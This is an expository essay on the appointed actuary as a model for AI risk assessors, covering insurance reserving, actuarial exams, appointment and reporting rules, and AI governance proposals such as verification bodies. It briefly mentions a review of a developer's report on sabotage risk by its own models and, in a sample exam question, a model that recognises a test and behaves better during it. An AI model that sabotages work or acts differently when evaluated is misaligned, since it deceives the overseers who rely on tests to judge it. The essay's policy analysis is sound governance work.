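# The actuarial profession and appointed actuaries as a template for AI risk assessors

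## What actuaries do and why they are compared with AI risk assessors

An actuary is a professional, qualified mainly by examination, who estimates the likelihood and cost of future events such as deaths, illnesses, storms and lawsuits. Most work for insurers, pension schemes or the consultancies that advise them, and some work for governments. In many countries, law or regulation requires an insurer to name an appointed actuary, who reports on what the company owes and has duties to both the company and the regulator.

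Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now make related judgements about whether a system could cause or enable an AI catastrophe, meaning an event of very large harm through misuse or loss of control. The first similarity with actuarial work is that a company with money at stake quantifies, or at least reaches a verdict on, a future loss that would fall largely on other people.

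### An insurer that looks solvent

Suppose an insurer collects £1 million by selling liability cover to 1,000 small builders at £1,000 each. People hurt by bad building work may need years to notice the damage, sue and settle, so by the end of the first year the insurer has paid only £100,000 in claims, plus £150,000 in expenses. It has paid every bill so far and has £750,000 left.

An insurer's financial health depends on its reserve, the amount it sets aside for claims it will have to pay. If an insurer closes its books with £750,000 in cash and its outstanding claims will cost £500,000, it has £250,000 to spare and could pay some of that to shareholders. If the claims will cost £900,000, it is already £150,000 short on the day it closes its books. An insurer is solvent if its assets at least cover what it owes (regulators usually demand a margin on top), and most of what it owes is an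 estimate.

Nobody can look up the true figure. An actuary estimates it from how often past claims arose, how large they were and how long they took to settle. The actuary must also judge whether the past is still a guide, since courts reinterpret contracts and people become more willing to claim. Managers have reasons to prefer a low estimate, because it raises this year's profit and makes low premiums look sufficient. As long as the company keeps growing, it can pay old claims with new premiums, which hides the shortfall.

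The builders cannot check any of this when they buy their policies. This is the usual argument for having a prudential regulator, a public authority that supervises financial firms to make sure they can keep their promises, and for requiring an actuary who has duties beyond those to the employer.

An actuary's signature gives the insurer's customers a defensible judgement from an identifiable person who has to answer for it, but it doesn't guarantee that the judgement is right. A committee of the profession warned in the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Roles of the Actuary in the Selection & Application of Actuarial Models* (2006, updated 2022) that outsiders often expect one right answer. Two actuaries who both follow accepted practice "can, and normally will, reach two different outcomes".

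### From life tables to "freedom with publicity"

Actuarial work grew out of life insurance, where an insurer may collect a premium fifty years before it pays the claim. In 1662 John Graunt, a London draper, showed that deaths in a large group follow a regular pattern, even though nobody can predict any individual death. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley used a mortality table to calculate what a person of a given age should pay for a life annuity.

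The mathematician James Dodson then worked out how to charge the same premium every year for life. The risk of dying rises with age, so a level premium is more than the cost of covering a policyholder in the early years and less than the cost in later ones. The company needs the early excess to cover those later years, even though it looks like profit, so somebody has to calculate how much to keep. Dodson died in 1757, and the company built on his method, the Society for Equitable Assurances on Lives and Survivorships, opened in London in 1762. Edward Rowe Mores, who led the project after him, specified that its chief official should be called the actuary, until then a word for the clerk who recorded the acts of church courts. Most rivals that did without such calculations failed or eventually adopted them. British actuaries later formed their own professional bodies, the Institute of Actuaries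 in London in 1848 and the Faculty of Actuaries in Scotland in 1856.

Parliament gave actuaries a public function after the Albert Life Assurance Company, which had taken over many smaller insurers, collapsed in 1869. The Life Assurance Companies Act of 1870 required new companies to deposit £20,000 and all companies to keep life insurance money in a separate fund. Each company also had to have an actuary investigate its financial condition, every five years for new companies and every ten for existing ones, and file a summary with the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce. The summary had to disclose the mortality table and interest rate used in the calculation.

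The Act did not say which table or rate to use, and it did not regulate premiums. Under this policy, called "freedom with publicity", a company could value its promises as it saw fit, as long as it disclosed how it did so. In Massachusetts, by contrast, Elizur Wright, an actuary and anti-slavery campaigner, had pressed for laws requiring life insurers to hold sufficient reserves. From 1858, state commissioners there calculated the required amount themselves on a fixed basis.

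Under the British policy, publishing a mortality table could discipline a company only if outsiders could tell a prudent table from a reckless one. In Victorian Britain, actuaries at competing insurers and writers in the specialist press were able to do this.

Actuaries of non-life insurance, which covers property, accidents and liability, followed in the early twentieth century. In some places, common rules of conduct came even later. Divine's *AI and the Actuary of Tomorrow* quotes Tom Wildsmith, a former president of the American Academy of Actuaries, as saying that actuaries in the United States had no standards to meet in order to practise before the Academy was founded in 1965. Wildsmith says the profession is defined by a responsibility that extends beyond employers and clients "to everyone who relies on the work we do". Halley's annuity calculation was already more than 270 years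 old in 1965, so actuaries had workable methods long before they had a fully organised profession. AI risk assessors may have to organise as a profession before they have workable methods.

### What an audit does

Insurers, like other large companies, also have their accounts audited, and the audit is the more familiar model for checking AI companies. An outside accountant examines the company's financial statements and gives an audit opinion on whether they fairly follow stated accounting rules. To form that opinion, the auditor decides how large an error would matter to a reader, tests the company's internal controls, and traces a sample of entries back to contracts, invoices and bank confirmations. The audit also covers estimates such as the reserve, but much of the work is comparing claims with records that already exist.

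*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls financial auditing perhaps the richest source of analogies for AI. Financial auditing shows that independent people can inspect highly sensitive information under professional rules. The paper also draws warnings from the failures at Enron and Wirecard, the danger of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients, and the lasting gap between what the public thinks an audit promises and what auditors undertake to do. It proposes that outsiders verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices against standards. An actuary's central task, by contrast, is to estimate a future loss, and for the most serious AI risks that estimate is what is most lacking.

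### Who signs for catastrophic risk from AI

Developers mostly assess their own catastrophic risk, which Brundage and colleagues describe as companies "checking their own homework". The people who judge whether a model is too risky to release work for a company racing to release it, and safety teams can face pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. An insurance regulator would recognise these pressures.

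Outsiders do review some of the work. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models. But Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, worked on terms set by private contract, and depended on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Few of them looked at how the company manages risk.

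*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments developers made at the Seoul AI summit all call for risk assessments but largely leave the method open. SB 53 comes closest to the Victorian policy, because it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments but lets them choose the method. However, it has no counterpart to the actuary, and there is no group of people trained to judge whether a published assessment is prudent.

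Newer schemes would have governments license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify AI developers against safety goals. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) traces the idea through several legislatures. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain IVOs that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it. The Institute objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifier. It would rather make liability insurance compulsory, so that whoever assesses the risk has capital at stake if the assessment is wrong.

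These schemes license organisations, whereas an appointed actuary is an individual who can lose their qualification. This difference matters as much to the actuarial comparison as the previous feature.

No comparable qualification exists for AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers much more than catastrophic risk, including bias audits and routine performance tests, but even in this wider field it found the existing certificates hard to judge. None was issued by an organisation accredited by the national accreditation service. The government decided to work towards a profession but thought that setting up a regulated body and a professional standard at once "may be premature". It planned a consortium to do the preparatory work, which is to include drafting a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, according to *Government launches new consortium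 to build trust in AI*, published by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. A regulator who receives an insurer's reserve estimate knows what examinations the person who signed it has passed, whereas a developer may choose anyone to sign an estimate of catastrophic risk.

### Institution and methods

Whether the actuarial model suits AI depends on both the profession's institutional arrangements and its methods. The institutional arrangements include examinations, legal appointment, signed opinions, a duty to the regulator and the threat of discipline. The methods are the techniques actuaries use to turn past losses, simulations and judgement into a number. Either could transfer without the other. A developer could adopt the mathematics but leave its analysts answerable only to their manager, or a legislature could create a protected, accountable office whose holder must often report that the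 evidence supports only a very wide range of estimates.

Most proposals to apply the actuarial model to AI cover only part of it, and they tend to fall on one side of this distinction or the other. The closest match on the institutional side, *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023), leaves out actuaries. It proposes an "AI Architect", modelled on doctors, lawyers and engineers, who would belong to a profession regulated by statute and would have to sign off certain AI systems during development and deployment. The architect's professional duties would override duties to the employer, as they do for a solicitor who works inside a company, and the law would protect the architect from dismissal for fulfilling them. In return, the architect would need insurance against negligence claims and could be struck off the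 register. NiFhaolain and colleagues suggest that governments begin by requiring an architect for the AI systems they buy.

Much of that could describe an appointed actuary. The architect certifies that a system was built with due care and that explanations of its decisions are accurate. Unlike an actuary, however, the architect does not estimate how likely a rare disaster is or how large it might be.

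Other authors discuss estimating AI risk but not creating a role like the appointed actuary's. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) urges the firms that build catastrophe models for insurers, such as Verisk and Moody's RMS, to start modelling AI catastrophes and accumulation risk, which is the danger that one cause leads many policyholders to claim at once. It also suggests that the US Federal Insurance Office could prompt this work. Each year the office asks insurers that cover terrorism to model a particular attack, and it could choose one that AI made possible.

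Two British actuaries, Byrne and Davis (2024), gave a talk for the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, *AI : X-Risk*, in which they drew a decision tree that runs from the arrival of very advanced AI, through success or failure in controlling it, to human survival or extinction. They built similar trees for climate change and meteor strikes to compare the risks. They labelled the probabilities as illustrations, and for outside evidence they had to use surveys and public forecasts rather than records of losses. One set of forecasts put the existential risk at 60% if human-level AI arrived between 2025 and 2029 and at 6% if it arrived after 2060. They said actuaries can read critically and influence research and perhaps government policy, but they did not suggest appointing anyone to a post.

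Actuaries have applied their approach outside insurance before. The University of Exeter's *Actuaries call for policymakers to consider risk of climate 'ruin'* announced a report on climate change that treats the survival of global society as a matter of "Planetary Solvency", to be managed with the same attention to worst cases that an insurer owes its policyholders. The report is a precedent for the way of thinking, but climate scientists could supply physical models and a long record of measurements, and nobody has an equivalent for AI.

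AI risk assessors could also draw on methods from outside the actuarial profession. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) borrow a technique from nuclear power and aerospace in which an assessor traces the pathways by which a system could fail and estimates how likely and how severe each would be. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds the established methods of safety-critical industries of limited use for frontier systems.

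Actuaries themselves have doubts about how widely their models apply. The American Academy of Actuaries committee wrote that actuarial models normally start from recorded experience, and that actuaries improve them by comparing results with what then happens. It added that the models do not necessarily cover very infrequent catastrophes that past data does little to predict, such as meteorite impacts or an unknown, highly contagious plague. The Academy's *Interesting Times* collects stronger statements by actuaries. Sam Gutterman wrote in 2020 that events such as the pandemic and climate change make it hard to maintain that probability distributions can represent the future at all. A year later, Rod Lester judged it virtually impossible to set probabilities for events that are both highly uncertain and material, a description that fits an AI catastrophe fairly well.

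## How actuaries qualify by examination and experience

Actuaries qualify through professional bodies, usually while holding a job. They become associates first, then fellows. The United States has two main bodies. The Society of Actuaries (SOA) grew out of life insurance and pensions, and the Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS) covers property and casualty insurance, the American term for non-life insurance. Britain has one, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA). In both countries, some of the senior jobs that regulators care about require more than fellowship.

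### From first exam to fellowship

In the route set out in CAS's *Educational Journey 2025*, candidates begin with two three-hour multiple-choice papers, on probability and financial mathematics, plus university credits in economics, accounting and finance. They then take three online courses on insurance and data, followed by two four-hour papers in statistics. Exam 5 covers basic pricing and estimating claims, and Exam 6 covers regulation and financial reporting. In both, candidates write out calculations and short essays for human graders. Since January 2026, new associates have also had to pass a test in predictive analytics and complete a project within fifteen days. A two-day course on professionalism completes associateship. Fellowship requires three more four-hour papers, on advanced reserving (Exam 7), advanced pricing (Exam 8) and risk management (Exam 9).

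Most candidates fail most of the later papers at any given sitting. CAS (2026) reported these results for spring 2026:

| Exam | Subject | Sat | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAS-I | Statistics, first paper | 751 | 326 | 43.4% |
| MAS-II | Statistics, second paper | 577 | 285 | 49.4% |
| 5 | Basic pricing and reserving | 851 | 326 | 38.3% |
| 6 (US version) | Regulation and financial reporting | 638 | 232 | 36.4% |
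| 7 | Advanced reserving | 642 | 152 | 23.7% |

For comparison, ICAEW, a British body for chartered accountants, passed 94.1% of the candidates who sat its March 2026 paper on assurance, risk and reporting (ICAEW, 2026). The gap doesn't reflect difficulty alone, since pass rates also depend on who enters and how well prepared they are.

Only 23.7% of candidates passed Exam 7 in spring 2026, compared with more than half at several earlier sittings, which raises the suspicion that the examiners changed the passing standard. CAS's *Post Exam Summary Spring 2026* (2026) reports that, on questions repeated word for word from earlier years, a smaller share of this year's candidates met the required standard. The examiners also checked whether graders had marked consistently from one sitting to the next. They concluded that the passing standard had not changed and that the candidates had done worse.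 The SOA goes further with its probability exam by setting the pass mark in advance, using questions whose difficulty it has already measured. In May 2026, candidates needed to get about 71% right (SOA, 2026).

To become an SOA fellow, an associate takes four technical courses (each with its own exam), a course on decision making and communication, and an admissions course. SOA's *Fellow of the Society of Actuaries (FSA)* requires two of the technical courses to form a sequence in one practice area, and candidates choose the other two freely.

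The IFoA requires thirteen exams for fellowship: ten core papers, two specialist papers and one advanced paper. Fellowship also requires 36 months of logged work experience and three professionalism courses, according to the IFoA's *Chartered Actuary Fellow*. The IFoA recommends a total of 2,260 hours of study for the core and specialist papers, which is more than a year of full-time work, and most students fit it around a job. Graduates of IFoA-accredited universities can earn exemptions from the early papers.

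The British and American routes require experience at different stages. IFoA students must submit work experience and formal learning every year or lose the right to sit exams, according to IFoA's *Personal and Professional Development*. The CAS list of requirements includes no period of work. In the United States, experience becomes compulsory when an actuary wants to sign actuarial documents.

People who reach fellowship typically take six or seven years. The CAS's *Travel Time Report*, whose data stop in 2016, put the median at about 6.5 years from first actuarial job, within the five to seven years that the CAS board had set as a goal in 2002. Lee (2023), in *Time to qualify as an IFoA actuary*, looked up the careers of 415 people on the IFoA's lists of new qualifiers and found a median of 6.6 years to fellowship. Both medians exclude people who gave up, so they understate how long a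 beginner should expect to take.

### Who may sign in the United States

American states regulate insurance separately and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). NAIC's instructions determine who may sign a property and casualty insurer's statement of actuarial opinion, in which the appointed actuary judges whether the insurer's reserve is reasonable. The 2026 draft, *Actuarial Opinion*, limits the job to a "Qualified Actuary", defined by three conditions.

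A Qualified Actuary must meet the American Academy of Actuaries' US Qualification Standards, which set minimum education, experience and continuing education for anyone signing this kind of opinion. The actuary must also hold an accepted designation, meaning a professional title together with particular exams. The actuary must belong to a body that enforces the Academy's code of conduct and takes part in the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, so that regulators have somewhere to send complaints.

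In a later draft, the NAIC accepts a CAS Fellow who has passed the US version of Exam 6, or a CAS Associate who has passed both that exam and Exam 7. A Fellow of the SOA needs four named courses in general insurance, including one on general insurance in the United States. Fellowship is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for signing. A new Fellow who took the Canadian version of Exam 6, or whose technical courses at the SOA were on pensions, normally can't sign.

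Regulators care which exams an actuary has passed, as well as which title the actuary holds, partly because the signer of an opinion declares that the reserve meets the insurance laws of the insurer's home state. The signer needs to have studied those laws to make that declaration. Exam 6 covers when federal law overrides state regulation, how state accounting rules differ from ordinary company accounts, and how much capital an insurer must hold against catastrophes. CAS reported that many candidates struggled with all three topics in spring 2026. Exam 7 covers how to estimate reserves. Candidates learn, for example, to resample the gaps between a model's fitted values and the actual claims, which shows how far the estimate could plausibly move.

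The other reason to name exams is that a society can change what its title covers. When the SOA redesigned its fellowship for autumn 2025, it wanted a curriculum relevant to actuaries worldwide. It planned to move detailed local rules into optional certificates, according to SOA's *The Society of Actuaries Plans for Evolution of the FSA Pathway*. Candidates can now study American regulatory material or skip it. That is sensible for a society with members in many countries, but a state commissioner can no longer tell from the FSA title whether the holder knows American insurance law. A rule that names the exams still specifies what the actuary must have studied.

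Passing the exams does not show that an actuary has done the job. On first appointment, the actuary must give the insurer's board a file describing "responsible experience relevant to the subject" of the opinion, and state regulators may inspect it. An actuary who had spent thirty years in life insurance would have little to include if the opinion concerned another kind of insurance. Every year after that, the actuary must attest to having completed the required continuing education, and the CAS and SOA make the attestations public. The attestation is only the actuary's own declaration, but it would be easy to bring a disciplinary case over a false one.

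The NAIC allows exceptions, most of which leave a record. An Academy committee can find an actuary qualified for only particular kinds of insurance, and a state commissioner can approve someone who doesn't meet the definition. In either case, the insurer must attach the approval letter to the opinion every year, so any reader can see that the signer qualified by exception. People who earned a CAS title before 2021 without passing the named exams can rely on experience or continuing education instead, if they explain in their file how they learned the material.

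### Practising certificates in the UK

The IFoA handles the same problem with a separate licence, the practising certificate. Under its handbook, IFoA (2026), the scheme covers continuing roles that law, regulation or official guidance reserves for actuaries, and others that need actuarial skills and carry a strong public interest. IFoA's *Practising certificate types* lists eight categories, including the chief actuary of a life insurer, the chief actuary of a non-life insurer (with a separate version for those involved with Lloyd's, the London insurance market) and the scheme actuary, who advises the trustees of a pension scheme.

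Applicants for the certificate must show the competencies for the specific role and complete the IFoA's workshop for it. Holders renew every year by declaring that they still meet the criteria and reporting any change in their circumstances. The certificate therefore adds a yearly check of fitness for one role to a qualification that may be decades old.

It is hard to know how demanding the check is. The IFoA's *Practising Certificates*, a summary of casework for the year to September 2025, records 741 applications for the scheme actuary certificate. Of these, 714 were renewals, and the IFoA declined none of them. It asked 19 of the 27 new applicants for more information and turned down one. These figures are consistent with a lenient check, but also with a strict one that deters unsuitable people from applying.

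The profession runs this scheme itself. The government had planned to put the regulation of actuaries into law, and the IFoA campaigned against the plan, citing cost and competitiveness. According to the IFoA's *Professional standards*, the government dropped the plan in late 2025 and kept the voluntary arrangements between the IFoA and the Financial Reporting Council, the body that oversees auditors and actuaries. A profession of AI risk assessors that issued its own licences would have the same interest in keeping the rules easy on its members.

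### What the exams achieve

Years of exams give actuaries a common method. Graders at the Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS) expect candidates to show every calculation, list their assumptions and briefly explain their judgements. Two actuaries may still disagree on a reserve, but a reviewer can compare their work and find the assumption on which they differ. Reviewers of AI risk assessments often can't do this, because each developer sets out its reasoning in its own way.

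The exams also restrict entry to the profession. They require years of study, each later CAS exam costs $850 to enter, and the autumn 2025 sitting produced only 102 new Fellows, according to CAS. The exams keep out people who can't do the work, and probably some who could. An actuary who spent seven years earning a title that a disciplinary panel can take away has a reason to refuse an employer's preferred number. An AI safety researcher under similar pressure can resign, but has no title to lose by complying.

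Pass rates measure how selective an exam is, but they don't show that people who pass estimate reserves more accurately than people who fail. Testing whether the exam selects the right people would require comparing the later estimates of actuaries who did well with those of actuaries who barely passed, and the societies' published statistics don't include that comparison.

The syllabus also changes slowly. The CAS announced its predictive analytics requirement in 2023 and made it binding in January 2026, and Ackley's *ACAS Requirement Changes* confirms that anyone who qualified before the deadline never has to take it. The SOA announced changes to its fellowship in October 2017 and was still introducing them in 2021, according to Pribe and Anway's *Fellowship Education Changes*. The IFoA has promised a new curriculum by 2029, when its strategy ends. Old credits last a long time. *Stages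 of Growth*, a history of the SOA's exams in The Actuary, calculates that somebody who became an associate in 1970 and then stopped would today hold credit for every associateship requirement except one course.

A long lead time for syllabus changes does little harm in actuarial science, where the mathematics of 1970 is still correct, but an AI syllabus with a three-year lead time would test people on systems that developers had already replaced.

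Continuing education is supposed to fill the gap, and the IFoA offers its members an introductory course on AI. But members only record their learning, and nobody examines them on it. One IFoA member, Arnab Debnath, admitted he had seen the requirement as "a tick box exercise" before a group discussion changed his mind. AI risk assessors would probably need a short, stable exam at the start and then a test, perhaps every year, on whatever had changed since.

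A harder problem is that exams reward established methods. The CAS bases every question on readings it lists in advance. In one of its statistics papers, candidates must calculate the area under a curve that shows how well a model separates two groups. Several methods exist, but the CAS requires one so that graders can mark everyone consistently. A candidate who knows a better method gains nothing by using it. The examiners have some flexibility, and they accepted more than one answer to two ambiguous questions on Exam 8, but they need some standard of correctness to mark against.

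### What an exam for AI risk assessors could test

Much of the groundwork for AI risk assessment already has right answers that an exam could test, and probability is the easiest case. A question might describe a developer who runs 300 independent trials to see whether a model will do something dangerous, and it never does. Candidates would then work out how often the model might still do so in use. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives a p of about 1%, so by the usual 95% standard, the clean result doesn't rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 100 uses. A second part could have candidates identify the assumptions behind the answer. One is that the trials resemble real use, which fails if the model can recognise a test and behaves better during it.

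Examiners could also set questions on expert elicitation, the structured collection of probabilities from specialists. They might show candidates the record of an expert who gave each of ten events a 90% chance, when only six happened, and ask what is wrong with the forecasts. Or they could ask candidates to fix a leading questionnaire. For evaluation design, candidates might read a report on a model that failed a hacking task when given one hour and no internet access. A good answer would explain why this is weak evidence about a product that customers can run for days with full internet access.

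Threat modelling, which means working out who or what could cause harm and by what steps, is harder to mark. An examiner can deduct marks from a candidate who forgets that somebody might steal the model. But a marking scheme can include only the threats that the examiners have thought of, so a candidate who finds a new threat may score no better than one who invents an implausible one. Human graders could give credit for the quality of the argument, as CAS graders do when they ask for reasons behind a judgement. The graders would need to be experts, and they would still disagree about which threats are implausible.

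Beyond this point, there is no agreed view on how far a clean evaluation should lower the probability of catastrophe, or on how to combine estimates from two respected experts that differ a hundredfold. An examiner would have no grounds for marking any of the existential-risk forecasts in Byrne and Davis's talk right or wrong. Insurers, by contrast, can test reserving methods by comparing the estimate with the total they eventually pay in claims. The techniques in Exam 7 have been tested this way many times.

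American regulators require actuaries to pass Exam 6 and Exam 7. An AI equivalent of Exam 6 is feasible today, because candidates can be tested on the texts of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. For an equivalent of Exam 7, which covers estimating the loss itself, examiners would have almost nothing to mark answers against. A regulator could still license people who passed exams on the law and on the design of evaluations, provided the licence covered only that work. The Academy already approves some actuaries only for particular kinds of insurance. An AI risk assessor might likewise qualify to judge whether a developer had followed the law and tested its model competently, without claiming special authority on the probability of catastrophe.

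## How an appointed actuary is appointed, protected and made to report

An insurer chooses its own appointed actuary and pays the actuary's salary or fee. The law may then require that actuary to tell the regulator something the insurer would rather keep private. Suppose the managers of a small liability insurer have told shareholders that outstanding claims will cost £500,000, but the actuary estimates £900,000. The actuary can find reasons to lower the estimate, stick to it and risk losing the job, resign, or go to the regulator. Each option has drawbacks for the actuary, and much of the law on appointed actuaries is meant to change them.

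British actuaries have long seen this conflict as central to the job. The chairman of a 1992 seminar for aspiring appointed actuaries said the role needed technical knowledge and judgement but "above all" the ability to handle potential conflicts of interest (*The Role of the Appointed Actuary*, 1992, in the profession's journal). Peter Clark, as president of the Institute of Actuaries, complained that insurers were downgrading the role and called the appointed actuary "the one person who must, on occasion, say no to senior management" (*Actuaries sidelined*, in Liability Risk and Insurance).

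Most of the time, the actuary advises the company. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook makes advising the firm the principal duty of one such actuary, who deals with policies whose holders share in a fund's surplus. Duties to the state apply at particular moments, mostly when something has gone wrong or someone is leaving.

### Appointment

Under the British Act of 1870, a life insurer needed an actuary only for its periodic valuations. The Insurance Companies Amendment Act 1973 required a standing appointment. Every insurer with long-term business (mainly life insurance and annuities) had a month to appoint an actuary and had to fill any later vacancy as soon as practicable. The appointed actuary had to carry out the valuation, so a company could no longer keep one actuary for everyday advice and hire a more amenable one to value its liabilities.

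The company also had to notify the Secretary of State in writing within fourteen days of appointing an actuary or of an appointment ending. Through these notices, officials learned whom to ask about a company's finances and when that person had left, but the requirement gave the government no veto.

The role's remaining requirements were added over the following decade. By 1983 the valuation had become annual, the actuary had to be a Fellow aged at least 30, and the insurer had to attach the actuary's signed certificate to its balance sheet, according to the Faculty and Institute of Actuaries' *The Statutory Duties of the Actuary* (1983). Other countries copied the arrangement, as Chris Daykin of the Government Actuary's Department describes in *The Regulatory Role of the Actuary* (1999).

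In the United States, the NAIC's instructions set the appointment rules for property and casualty insurers. The NAIC can't legislate, so the instructions get their force from state law. For example, a California statute, reproduced on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires insurers to file the actuary's opinion in accordance with the NAIC's instructions.

The insurer's board, or a committee that reports directly to it, must appoint the actuary by 31 December of the year the opinion covers. Within five business days of a first appointment, the insurer must tell its home state's insurance commissioner who the actuary is, who made the appointment and when, and that the actuary is qualified. The insurer doesn't have to give notice again unless the board replaces the actuary or the actuary no longer qualifies.

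When the board appoints the actuary, the actuary is somewhat more independent of the finance director, whose results depend on the reserve. This independence may be limited, because executives often sit on boards and the board may receive the file on the actuary's qualifications through management.

The NAIC revised the instructions for 2026. Its *Blanks Agenda Item Submission Form* (2025) changes the accepted qualifications, data checks and disclosures. The changes leave the appointment rules alone and do not mention replacing an actuary. A working group adopted the proposal on 5 March 2026, according to the minutes of the NAIC's *Accounting Practices and Procedures (E) Task Force* (2026).

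Some insurers can be exempted from the requirement. An insurer whose annual premiums and reserves are each less than $1 million may instead file an officer's sworn statement of those amounts. An insurer can also apply for an exemption for financial hardship, which the NAIC presumes if the opinion would cost more than 1% of the insurer's capital and surplus or 3% of its premiums, whichever is less. The commissioner may refuse, and has good reason to be careful, because the reserves of insurers with very little capital most need checking.

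Canadian federal law requires an insurer's directors to appoint an actuary at their first meeting and to inform the Superintendent of Financial Institutions at once, according to a guide from the Society of Actuaries (2012). The actuary must be a Fellow of the Canadian Institute of Actuaries. In Australia, the insurer must make sure that its appointed actuary is eligible and "fit and proper" under the rules of the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA).

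Britain now requires a regulator's approval, not just notice. Reforms after the near-collapse of Equitable Life ended the appointed actuary's role at life insurers in 2004. Its closest successor is the Chief Actuary function, which exists at both life and non-life insurers. The Chief Actuary runs the team that coordinates the reserve calculations and tells the board how reliable they are. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers' finances, must approve the person before they take the role, so a board can't install a pliable candidate on its own authority.

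### Access to information

An appointed actuary relies for information on the people with the most reason to hide bad news. In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives the actuary the right to see the insurer's books at any time and to get explanations from its officers. An insurer that knowingly or recklessly gives the actuary materially false information commits a criminal offence.

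Australia's rules are in APRA's *CPS 320 Actuarial and Related Matters*, in force since 1 July 2026. An insurer must provide the information that the actuary "reasonably believes is necessary" for the role, so a finance director can't withhold a file just because they think it is irrelevant. The actuary can also ask to meet the insurer's committees, senior managers, and internal and external auditors. The insurer must pass on any information from APRA that may help the actuary, so managers can't hide the regulator's concerns from the person best placed to investigate them.

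American instructions rely more on documentation. The actuary's opinion names the person at the company who prepared the data, and the actuary must reconcile the data with the claims schedule in the insurer's annual filing. The NAIC tightened the reconciliation requirement for 2026 by specifying that it covers the data actually used in the analysis. Checking only the file the company originally sent is not enough, because the data may have changed before it entered the model.

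These rights cover only records that already exist. An insurer has to record its claims to pay them, but an AI developer has no similar need to test for a particular danger. An AI risk assessor with full access to a developer's files could still find that nobody had run the relevant test, and would need the power to have it run.

### The yearly report

An American appointed actuary must report to the board every year, and the board's minutes should record whether the actuary reported in person, by webinar or in writing. NAIC's *Regulatory Guidance on Property and Casualty Statutory Statements of Actuarial Opinion* (2026), still a draft in July, strongly encourages presenting in person. The balance sheet shows only one reserve figure, so the directors need to hear from the actuary how far claims could exceed it and why.

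A longer actuarial report supports the opinion, with enough detail for another actuary to evaluate the work. The public doesn't see it, but the insurer must keep it for seven years, and from May a state commissioner can demand it on two weeks' notice. An actuary who skews an estimate therefore leaves evidence that a regulator's own actuary can read.

In Canada, the actuary must meet the directors or their audit committee at least once each financial year to report on the company's financial position. The Superintendent can also direct the actuary to report on the company's expected future condition, so that the report covers threats not yet reflected in the accounts.

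The Australian report is the broadest. Each year the actuary writes a Financial Condition Report, which covers matters including the adequacy of premiums, the insurer's own reinsurance, its investment strategy and its likely future profitability. If the actuary leaves out a prescribed topic as immaterial, they must briefly explain why in the report. If the outlook on any topic is adverse, the actuary must recommend a remedy. The actuary must give the insurer the report early enough for the board to use it in preparing the annual regulatory accounts, and the insurer must send it to APRA within three months of the end of the period.

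A required annual report to the regulator helps protect an actuary who is under pressure from managers. Without one, telling the regulator about a weak reserve is exceptional, and managers will take it as hostile. The annual report lets the actuary disclose the problem in a document everybody expects. To keep it out, managers would have to persuade the actuary to sign a misleading report, which is much riskier than asking the actuary not to contact the regulator.

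Writing reports can also take time away from the advice they are meant to support. Actuaries Digital's *The Appointed Actuary Role* says that APRA began a review of the role in 2016, after compliance work had left appointed actuaries less time to advise boards on strategy. That review led to the current Australian framework, under which the board must approve a written policy on which matters need actuarial advice, which of those the appointed actuary must handle personally, and how the insurer will handle conflicts of interest. The board must consider the actuary's advice before approving the policy, and the actuary must comment in the yearly report on any concerns about how it is working.

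### When the insurer rejects the advice

An insurer can usually disregard its actuary's figure, because the directors are responsible for the accounts. If the figure were always binding, the actuary would go from advising the company to setting its profits.

In Australia, an insurer may reject its actuary's advice on the value of its insurance liabilities, but it must notify the regulator, APRA, if it does not accept the advice in a material respect. Under the version of APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 320 Actuarial and Related Matters* (2026) that takes effect on 1 January 2027, the insurer must do this by the day its annual regulatory accounts are due, or within ten business days if the actuary gave the advice outside the yearly reports.

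In the £900,000 case, if the board enters £500,000 in the accounts despite the actuary's advice, the company itself has to report that it departed from that advice, so the actuary doesn't have to accuse anyone. APRA can then ask why, or require a separate actuarial review of whatever it specifies.

This resembles the Victorian policy of "freedom with publicity", except that the disclosure goes to a regulator with its own experts. It applies only once the actuary has given formal advice. If the finance director persuades the actuary to lower the estimate before anyone writes it down, the insurer has not rejected any advice and does not have to notify the regulator.

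American insurers also choose the reserve they report, but if the actuary doesn't endorse it in the actuarial opinion, the commissioner learns of this through the ordinary annual filing.

### Permission to report and duty to report

Some problems are too urgent to leave until the yearly report. An actuary who wants to take one to a regulator must first deal with confidentiality, because they learned the facts as the company's employee or adviser.

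Section 342 of the Financial Services and Markets Act removes this obstacle in British law. An actuary breaches no duty by giving a regulator information or an opinion, whether or not the regulator asked for it, if the actuary acts in good faith and reasonably believes it is relevant to the regulator's functions. A 2013 whistleblowing guide for actuaries, on the website of the investment body CFA UK, also describes the professional duty of confidentiality to an employer or client as "not absolute".

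If an actuary is only permitted to report, managers can treat the choice to do so as a betrayal. They can also argue beforehand that the figures are not quite bad enough, or that the report could wait until the company has raised new capital. A duty to report lets the actuary respond to all of this by saying that reporting is required.

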